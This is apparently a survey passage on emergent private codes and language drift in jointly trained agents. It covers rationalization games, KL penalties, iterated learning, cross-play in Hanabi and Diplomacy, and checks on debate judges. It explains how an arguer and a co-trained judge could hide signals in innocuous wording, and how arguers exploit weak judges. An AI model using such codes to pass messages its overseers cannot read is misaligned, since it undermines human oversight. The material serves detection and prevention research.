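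To fix this, Liu and colleagues give both networks the same encoder, which turns words into internal representations, but separate small output layers. The two networks then learn at the same speed. The encoder must also process whole reviews for the generator, which should make it harder for the encoder to specialise in hyphens. Sharing the encoder raised agreement with human annotations by up to 10.3% over the best earlier methods. They also offer a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor cannot distinguish one meaningless selection from another, but it assumes that adding a meaningless word to a review leaves the rest of the selection unchanged. A generator that marks negative reviews with their first comma breaks this assumption, because it would switch to an earlier comma if someone inserted one.

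Three years later, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), a team with the same lead author, tested how easily a predictor learns from noise. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, they trained a generator only to select about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but not on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little ordinary evidence about the label. By itself, the experiment shows a predictor overfitting to noise. A working code would also need a generator that learns to repeat the pattern.

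The selection itself can create that pattern even if the dataset has no misleading correlations. For example, a dataset might contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all with full stops, so the presence of a full stop gives no information about the label. If an untrained generator happens to select a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, 60% of the selections with a full stop come from positive reviews. This correlation exists only in the predictor's input, so cleaning the dataset cannot prevent it. Once the predictor uses the correlation, the imbalance grows as it did with the hyphens.

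To detect such patterns, the 2025 team trained an attacker to select words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. Attacks on the original method often succeeded, though some may have used real evidence, since a positive review can contain a complaint. The team then trained the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects, which lowered the success rate to about 50%. Adding this step to the shared encoder further improved agreement with human annotations, which suggests the shared encoder had not removed the problem.

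Degeneration has also appeared in systems built for other purposes. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) found it in most cases, and it tended to involve position, often the first sentence. The paper addressed this by discarding versions of the model whose selections for different labels came from noticeably different parts of the document. Stronger networks do not necessarily help, as *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found more severe degeneration with pretrained language models such as BERT.

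### A guarantee with conditions

Wäldchen and colleagues asked when one can prove that an explanation carries information. Their Merlin-Arthur classifier, a relative of prover–verifier games, has three players. Merlin selects part of an input to help Arthur, the judge, name the correct class, while Morgana selects part of it to make him name the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who made the selection, and he may answer "Don't know".

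Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and all the pictures show both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur sea for a boat and sky for an island. Morgana can then get Arthur to answer "island" by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur does better if he answers "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show him something found in only one class, such as a hull.

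The guarantee uses two error rates that developers can measure on test data. Let *c* be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selections, and *s* the rate at which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each for whichever class is worse. *Precision* is the probability that another picture containing the selected feature belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, average precision is at least

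1 − *c* − *ks*/(1 − *c* + *ks*),

where *k* reflects the dataset and Morgana's skill. With *c* = 5% and *s* = 2%, the guaranteed precision is 92.9% if *k* is 1, 77.6% if it is 10 and 43.7% if it is 50. The last figure is worthless, since a feature that gives no information has a precision of 50%.

The two things that raise *k* are a weak Morgana and a quirk of some datasets. If Morgana rarely finds the misleading features that Merlin could have found, a low *s* means little. As an example of the quirk, suppose one class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and a seventh that shows six kinds of fruit. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and a seventh that shows all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. But each particular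 fish occurs in one picture of each class, so its precision is only 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues know of no way to rule out this quirk in a real dataset, though they conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming that *k* is small.

They also tried to induce a code. Using census records, they trained a classifier, Arthur, to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one field of each record and was penalised for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When Arthur was required to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. Under a larger penalty, Merlin stopped showing sex, and accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

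For that experiment, the researchers removed marital status and family relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they left these fields in, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur someone's sex. The guarantee covers information about the class, but a person still has to recognise what an informative field stands for.

Morgana's opposition helps because Arthur must judge each selection by itself. In debate, he would see both players' selections together, and Wäldchen and colleagues show that a code can then survive. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, with (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) and (5, 4) in the other. Merlin always reveals the smaller number. If Arthur sees a 3 in first place, he infers (3, 4), although a 3 there is equally common in both classes. Morgana can add only the 4, which confirms the answer. If Arthur judged the 4 alone, he would take it for the smaller number,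 infer (5, 4) and name the wrong class.

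## Measuring language drift and anchoring agents to human language, 2019–2021

The generators in rationalization games could only select words that a person had written. Agents that compose their own messages can also change the language, as Facebook's negotiating bots did in 2017. From 2019, researchers built games to measure that change and compare ways of preventing it. Their networks were tiny next to today's language models, so the scores below are only of historical interest. The distinction between anchors that preserve only grammar and those that also preserve meaning still applies.

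Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift. In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener tries to pick the scene the speaker meant. Both earn reward when the listener is right.

| Kind of drift | What departs from human usage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Fluency and grammar | "it is camping camping", with more repetitions | Probability of the message under a language model |
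| Semantic | What the words stand for | "the tent is in the tree", for a tent on the ground | Probability of the message under a captioning model that has the picture |
| Pragmatic | What the listener takes the message to convey | "Mike has a hat", when this is true of both scenes | Gap between the success of the co-trained listener and that of people |

The drift in the hat example is the hardest to detect because the sentence is grammatical and true. A person could only guess which of the two scenes was meant, yet the co-trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as "Mike has a yellow hat", or to signal the brightness of the pixels.

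To isolate this kind of drift, the researchers built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target scene. When training changed only the choice of caption, the co-trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The two agents had developed a partly private code made of true English sentences. A debater and a co-trained judge could develop a similar code through the debater's choice of true statements.

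### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which every message had a correct English version to compare it with. It works as follows:

1. Agent A learns to translate French into English, and agent B learns to translate English into German, both from transcripts of TED talks.
2. A receives a French caption from a collection of 30,000 photographs and writes an English message.
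3. B translates the message into German. Training raises the probability that B gives to the correct German caption, and A's reward is the logarithm of that probability.
4. The researchers compare A's message with the English caption of the same photograph, which they keep out of the training.

A is the speaker, and B is a listener that learns alongside it. Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They also capped A's messages at the length of the French caption, because A otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

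| Training in the game | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| B only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language-model constraint | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with constraint and grounding | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Under task reward alone, B's German improved by about 8 points while A's English worsened by about 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, A's message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table", but B still wrote "ein älterer mann" (an older man). One pair of agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have learned this meaning during the game.

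The language-model constraint adds to A's reward the log probability of its message under a separate model of English. Visual grounding adds a score for how well the message matches the photograph, according to a network trained to pair pictures with captions. With task reward alone, A used "to" in 22% of the cases where the human translation had it, and the language-model constraint raised this to 55%. But it raised the rate for nouns only from 38% to 39%, and lowered the rate for adjectives from 32% to 21%. Adding grounding to the language-model constraint raised nouns to 43% and adjectives to 33%.

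The constraint restored the grammar of the messages but little of their content. Agents trained with the constraint alone wrote slightly more probable English than agents trained with both the constraint and grounding, but their messages were worse translations. Lee and colleagues still found some swaps like "punk" for "child" with the constraint alone, but none after they added grounding.

Both anchors improved the German translations, perhaps because they left the agents fewer possible codes to search through. Grounding, however, needs a picture for each message. An argument about whether a proof is valid has no matching picture, so an equivalent anchor would need some other evidence about what the argument describes.

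### The KL penalty and two swapped words

The anchor that became standard for language models measures drift from an earlier copy of the model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model on the scores of a second model, which predicted what people would prefer. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, they used the reward

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)].

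Here *r* is the predicted preference, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the response under the model in training, ρ(*y* | *x*) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become 20 times as likely to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.3.

The average of this logarithm over the trained model's responses is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the trained model from the original. It measures how much more probable those responses are under the trained model than under the original, and it is zero only if the two models give every text the same probability. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the predicted preferences were reliable. In tasks where people judged only the style, the researchers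 also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Whether such a penalty protects meaning depends on what information the reference model has. Suppose a speaker sees a red ball or a blue ball, equally often, and says either "the ball is red" or "the ball is blue". The reference is a plain language model that cannot see the picture, so it gives each sentence a probability of ½. An English speaker says "red" for the red ball every time. The ratio of the speaker's probability to the reference model's is 1/½ = 2, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.069. A speaker who has swapped the two words says "blue" for the red ball every time and gets the same penalty. With a listener who uses the same code, either speaker also earns full reward.

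Now give the reference model the picture, and suppose it names the colour correctly with probability 0.95:

| Speaker's code | Reward with a matching listener | Penalty if the reference has no picture | Penalty if the reference has the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| "Red" and "blue" swapped | 1 | 0.069 | 0.300 |

The swapped messages are exactly as fluent as the English ones, and each sentence occurs as often as before, so an anchor on form does not favor English. Havrylov and Titov (2017) used a penalty of this kind in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, with a reference model that had no access to the picture. They warned that the word "red" might not refer to red in the resulting code. The penalty also lowered the agents' success in a game with 128 pictures to choose from, from 95.65% to 52.51%, the same rate that a listener achieved with captions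 written by people.

Ziegler and colleagues use the original model as the reference. It receives the prompt, so it corresponds to the last column of the table. The penalty preserves the meanings of words only to the extent that the original model gives true statements a higher probability than false ones. If the prompt contains a long proof and the original model gives "valid" and "invalid" a probability of ½ each, the penalty is the same for both words, as it was for the model without the picture.

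The penalty is also weak where a writer has several equally natural options. Suppose the original model opens half its arguments with "Note that" and half with "Clearly", whether or not the answer is right. An arguer that uses one opening only for right answers and the other only for wrong ones incurs a penalty of 0.069 per argument at β = 0.1. If the arguer gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer, using this code is worthwhile once it raises the acceptance rate by about 7 percentage points.

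The picture game provides a test of such a penalty, since Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned a captioning model with and without one. Without it, the average log probability of a message under a language model was −442, compared with about −9 before fine-tuning. With it, the figure was about −12, so the penalty prevented nearly all of the structural drift. It did less for communication with people:

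| Speaker | Success with co-trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning model frozen, reward only selects a caption | 83% | 86% |

Even with the penalty, reward training made the speaker worse at communicating with people. The co-trained listener was part of the cause. When the speaker trained instead with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, people's success rose from 69% to 75%.

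In the last row, the frozen model proposes 20 captions, and a separate component learns from reward to choose the one that best distinguishes the two scenes. This was the only one of the four approaches in which reward training helped people. It works only if the frozen model proposes a suitable caption, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to do badly with more general language models, whose proposals might not fit the situation at all.

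### Mixing human examples with self-play

Another remedy is to keep teaching the agents from human examples while they play. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) named this family of methods *supervised self-play* in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. Self-play updates raise the agents' reward in the game, and supervised updates make them imitate a dataset of people, or of programmed experts, playing it in the target language. The methods differ in how they schedule the two kinds of update.

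Lowe and colleagues found that agents should learn from human examples before they begin self-play. Suppose that agents start with self-play and come to use "red" for blue things and "green" for red things. They then learn from human examples that "red" means red, but the examples don't include "green". Now both words mean red, and no word means blue. In an experiment with ten words and human examples for only four, agents that began with self-play ended up with overlaps and gaps like these. Agents that began with the examples kept the four words, and during self-play they spread the other words over the remaining meanings. However, human examples anchor only the words they cover, and agents can still settle on an arbitrary convention for the others.

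In a second game, with photographs and English captions, agents trained with a single phase of supervision followed by self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Most rounds of self-play lowered the agents' performance in English, but the supervised rounds that followed raised it by more. Lowe and colleagues describe self-play as a regularizer, meaning that it steers the agents towards languages that both fit the examples and work in the game. They also trained 50 pairs separately and distilled them into one agent, which understood English better than agents from a single run.

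These experiments used one-message games and a vocabulary of at most 100 words, and none of the agents were pretrained on a large body of general text. The method also needs examples of people doing the task, which are hardest to get when people can't do it well.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a remedy that would need no human text after the start. They borrowed from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears only a limited sample picks up the regular patterns more easily than the exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear. In the translation game, their algorithm repeats these steps:

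1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the *students*, to make a pair of *teachers*.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps, during which their English may drift.
3. Have the teacher sender translate a set of French captions, and train the student sender to imitate the results for only 200 steps.
4. Keep the student sender fixed and train the student receiver on the task for 300 steps, so that it adapts to the new messages.

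The first students, the "seed" in the name, are the agents that learned from human translations. Lu and colleagues compared the method with supervised self-play, in which they varied the weight on imitating human text. The scores below come from the point in each run when the German was best. They are not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' scores because the training method differed.

| Training in the game | English message | German translation |
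|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Task reward alone | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

In supervised self-play, a heavier weight on the supervised loss protected the English but eventually hurt the German. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and left the English score where it started. In most rounds, the student's messages were also more probable English than the teacher's, which is consistent with brief imitation filtering out oddities. When the researchers stopped the method partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English quickly deteriorated.

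However, the filter targets irregular usage, and a word swap can be perfectly regular. A teacher that always writes "punk" for "child" gives its student a pattern as simple as the English one. The method protects against this swap by giving the teacher little time to drift and starting the student with the older usage. Lu and colleagues measured meaning by how often a separate network could find the right photograph from the message. That rate stayed at about 22% while fluency improved. The method also failed on rare words. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the sender wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

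Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the same game, and it did worse than task reward alone on both languages. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards varied output, which adds noise to the messages. Their reference model was trained on English captions and did not see the French sentence, so it again anchored only the form of the messages. They also note that supervised self-play amounts to minimising a KL divergence in the other direction. The penalty discourages the model from writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, whereas supervision discourages it from assigning low probability to human text.

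Later the same year, the team found weaknesses in both methods (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*). In run after run, agents trained with supervised self-play kept their English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse. The updates from the task and from the human text had been roughly unrelated, but they began to conflict at the collapse. The team suspected a mismatch between the TED talks and the picture captions but did not establish the cause. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its senders gave much lower probability to human translations.

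The combined method, *supervised seeded iterated learning*, adds the human text in step 2, when the teachers train on the task. The students still only imitate the teachers. This method avoided the collapse and finished with the best English score, and its German was about as good as that of the other methods. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, but not as well as supervised self-play. All of this evidence comes from a single translation game for which human translations already existed.

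### One executor and several instructors

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, tried to keep word meanings stable without using human text during reward training. They studied pairs in which an *instructor* writes a command and an *executor* carries it out. They hypothesized that a word's meaning is harder to change when several instructors use the word for different purposes.

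They proved this for a very small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor presses one of the two buttons. The right button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. Let *a* be the probability that the instructor says "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and let *b* be the probability that the executor follows a command in its English sense. The pair succeeds with probability

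*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

because two inversions cancel out. Reward therefore raises *a* whenever *b* is above ½, and raises *b* whenever *a* is above ½. Suppose the executor starts with a slight preference for English, *b* = 0.6, but the instructor starts at *a* = 0.3. The instructor is further from ½ than the executor, so it wins, and both numbers fall to 0. The pair then plays perfectly with the meanings inverted. This happens whenever *a* + *b* starts below 1.

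We can add a second task with the buttons reversed, so that blue is right for a triangle. It has its own instructor, which also starts at 0.3, and the two instructors share the executor. At first, the two tasks push the executor in opposite directions with equal force, so *b* stays at 0.6. Since *b* is above ½, each instructor does better by adopting the English meanings. Once they begin to, both tasks reward the executor for following English more closely, and *b* rises to 1.

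The theorem represents each agent by a single number, so an agent can't, for example, send the same message for both shapes. It assumes that the executor's number starts above ½, that the instructors start out identical, that the tasks conflict exactly and that learning proceeds in infinitely small steps. Jacob and colleagues left larger games and more complex agents to future work.

They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies of swordsmen, spearmen, archers, cavalry and dragons. The instructor chose from the 500 commands human players used most often, and the executor controlled the units. Both learned first from records of 5,392 human games and then from wins and losses. For the multitask version, they changed which units were strong against which, and trained one executor with a separate instructor for each of three sets of rules.

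To measure drift, they told the executor to build a certain type of unit and recorded which type it built. For each type requested, they calculated what share of the units built were of each type. In a table of these shares, the correct units lie on the diagonal, and without drift all the other shares would be 0. Those other shares added up to 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after multitask training, a third less.

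Some words drifted more than others. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen won more often. This change of meaning increased reward, unlike the swap of "red" and "blue", and anchors have to resist both kinds of drift.

The multitask executor also worked better with an instructor that had learned only from people, winning 60.7% of games compared with 48.4% for the executor trained on one set of rules. The instructor could only choose from human commands, so the experiment could not produce structural drift and does not show how well the method works for agents that write freely.

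### Anchors in current training

Of these ideas, the KL penalty has survived most visibly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty, in the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, as a typical part of training on human preferences, and justifies it by the risk that a model will exploit errors in the predicted preferences. KL divergence is also still used to define drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure it in the direction that corresponds to supervision, by how poorly a model predicts human text. They prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach.

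Developers now use similar anchors to preserve skills as well as English. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a language agent that lost abilities missing from its latest training examples. The remedies included adding a KL penalty towards a frozen copy and raising the share of examples of one weakened skill from 15% to 35%. Another trained model produced those examples, much as the teachers do in seeded iterated learning.

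The KL penalty can also keep a model from finding better solutions. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the original model is about the next word, and reports better results on addition problems than with the standard penalty. The trained model can then depart freely from the original wherever the original was unsure. An arbitrary code between an arguer and a judge trained together would also incur the least penalty there, for example in the choice between "Note that" and "Clearly".

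## Testing agents with partners they never trained with, 2020–2022

Anchors such as the KL penalty compare a trained agent with a model of human text. Agents also form conventions in games without words, for example about what it means to discard a card. Researchers who study cooperative games test for these conventions without human data. They train several teams separately, then pair players from different teams. Players earn a *self-play* score with their own training partners and a *cross-play* score with strangers. According to Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, the standard interpretation of a large gap between the two scores is that the players depend on arbitrary conventions from their own training run.

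### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Players who train together settle at random on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 every time. When two players from separate runs meet, the probability that they settled on the same lever is 1/9, so their expected score is 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the odd lever. Ordinary self-play does not favour that lever, because 0.9 is less than the 1.0 that players in a single run can earn with any of the other nine.

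*Other-Play* changes the partner an agent trains with. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the average score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable in the game. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player at the start of every game, so one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. The odd lever keeps its label. A player that always picks "lever 3" now averages 0.11 even in training, while two players that pick the odd lever score 0.9.

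Over 30 runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both with the partners they trained with and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with strangers. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, another can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the options have no labels both sides know, so agents can't coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, as people do when they pick Grand Central Station as a meeting place in New York.

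Other-Play can remove every code without leaving agents another way to communicate. For example, if training randomly swapped Paul Revere's one-lantern and two-lantern signals, any code would succeed half the time, which is no better than ignoring the lanterns. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery*, a 2021 extension to messages with no prior meaning, avoids this by assuming that sending messages takes energy and that some meanings are more common than others. If lantern oil is expensive and an attack by land is more likely, "one if by land" burns less oil on average than the opposite code, so two strangers could both arrive at it.

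### Hanabi

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. A team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order within its colour, up to 25. Players can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Because hints are scarce, good teams use them to convey more than their literal content.

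The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them, which gives 5! = 120 possible relabellings. They trained twelve teams with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict which cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
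| Standard, with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard, with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they did not reveal the conventions that made agents play badly with partners they hadn't trained with. In one mismatched pair, the same colour hint meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Shuffling the colours removes conventions tied to a particular colour, but one of the Other-Play agents still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes the more basic objection that an optimal algorithm for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it still has to break some ties arbitrarily.

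Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

### Reading hints literally

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to stop agents from reading arbitrary meanings into each other's moves. Suppose a player in a card game learns from a hint that one of her cards is green, and the rules guarantee that the hint is true. If she and her partner only point out playable cards, she can also infer that the card is playable, but a stranger might not follow that convention.

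In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects the partner to play well from now on. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only the card's colour, because a random player would be as likely to point out a useless green card as a useful one. The training program draws a set of hidden cards that fits this literal reading, tries the agent's move on those cards, simulates the partner's reply and uses the result to update the agent.

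A toy game shows why agents need different assumptions about past and future play. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can end the game for 1 point, signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet. Bob can then stop for 0.5 points or guess, which adds 10 if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong. Pairs trained together through self-play use the light and earn 10. When paired with agents from other runs, they earn 10 or −10, because about half of the runs learn the opposite code.

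If Bob treats the light as random, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he stops for 0.5. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall, and so does an Alice from any other training run. If she also expected Bob to act randomly in future, removing the wall to inform him would be pointless, and she would end the game.

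Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a single solution for a given starting policy, so separate runs should converge on it. They then repeat it. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on, which brings inference about the partner back in a fixed order. They tested the agents in Hanabi, including with a bot that imitates human players:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitator |
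|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play agents did better than level 1 agents in cross-play but much worse with the human imitator, probably because Other-Play runs consistently settled on conventions about card numbers. Other-Play agents scored only 4.05 with an agent that the researchers had pushed towards colour hints. Cross-play between Other-Play runs therefore could not expose a habit that all the runs shared, though Hu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

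Results with people were similar. In an experiment described in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 participants gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings for teamwork, but a higher cross-play score did not by itself make people prefer an agent.

Cross-play also doesn't identify the convention it detects. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions more directly. For each card played, it calculates the exact chance of failure given only what the rules guarantee, then compares that with how often such plays fail. Compared with this prediction, level 1 agents failed 1.57 percentage points less often, level 5 agents 21.68 points less often, and human players from an online community 26.16 points less often. The human players relied on conventions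 more than any of the agents did, but their community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers.

### Diplomacy, with and without human play

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for control of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they cannot send messages. All players move at once, and a unit can support an ally's attack only if its order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to guess which of several good plans the other has in mind.

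Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. In a two-player version, which has no allies, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the rest would score 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games.

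| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent initialised from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent initialised from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Two DORA agents that differed only in their random seed each did badly when playing among copies of the other, which lack of skill cannot explain. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play can settle on many different equilibria, some of which are very unlike human play.

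The next year, an overlapping team trained Diplodocus, an agent anchored to human play (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). During planning, each simulated player maximises its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from one that imitates people. Once planning has settled, the probability of a move is proportional to

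τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%. If the two moves score equally, the simulated player keeps the human proportions whatever the value of λ. If B scores 0.02 more, the player chooses B 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 65% of the time when it is 0.01. So human convention decides between equally good moves, and a better move can still override it. The imitation policy also sees the board, so it anchors what a move means in context, as a captioning model that sees the picture does for words.

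When Diplodocus models the other players, it draws λ from a range of values, because people differ in how closely they follow convention. It uses a low λ for its own moves. In a 200-game tournament with one agent and six people in each game, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. An agent trained purely to beat imitations of people averaged 23%, but 50 games per agent were too few to distinguish its performance from that of Diplodocus.

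Agents that started from human play and then trained freely made less and less human-like moves as training went on. In a mixed population of agents, one trained this way scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%. A version that kept using the human policy to propose moves during training scored 20%, and the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. Language models also start from human behaviour, so by analogy a debater that begins in fluent English may need to be kept close to human language throughout its training.

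### Exchanging judges and readers

The same test should work for judges of arguments, though none of these experiments involved them. A developer could train ten pairs of arguer and judge from different seeds, then give every judge the arguments from all ten arguers. Suppose that in five runs "Note that" marks a right answer and "Clearly" a wrong one, and that the other five runs use the opposite code. Each judge would always be right with its own arguer. Of the nine other arguers, four share its code and five use the opposite one, so its accuracy with those nine would be 4/9, or 44%. The judges would also disagree about the same transcript, which would reveal the problem even on questions with no known answer.

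Accuracy could drop even if there were no code. An unfamiliar style might confuse a judge, or one run might have produced a poor arguer, which is why Wolski and colleagues discard agents with low self-play scores. An arguer can also exploit one judge's errors without the judge's cooperation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models earned very high scores from the small judges used in their training, while their scores from a much larger judge declined.

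It is unclear whether agents trained from different random seeds differ enough to test how an agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Wolski and colleagues also varied details of the training code, and cross-play scores were about the same between versions of the code (4.85) as within a version (4.89). They tested only Other-Play agents in a single game.

Human readers can provide a further check. In the picture game, they exposed a partly private code made of true English sentences. To check debaters and a judge, people would read the arguments without seeing the judge's verdict and reach their own. This works only for arguments that people can evaluate. Other models can read more text, and researchers have since had models from one training seed read text written by models from another.

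### Conventions that every run inherits

Separately trained Hanabi agents start from different random networks, whereas arguers and judges built on one language model start with the same tendencies. If that model tends to write "Clearly" before a weak argument, every judge could learn to treat the word as a *tell*, a surface feature they rely on instead of checking the argument. The judges would then agree with each other, and cross-play would not reveal the problem.

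*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models already have conventions in common before they play together. In a simplified form of Hanabi with two equally good codes, different models wrote programs that coordinated almost perfectly with each other. The models had independently chosen the code that follows alphabetical order, with A matched to 1 and C to 2. Agents can therefore get a high cross-play score while using an arbitrary code.

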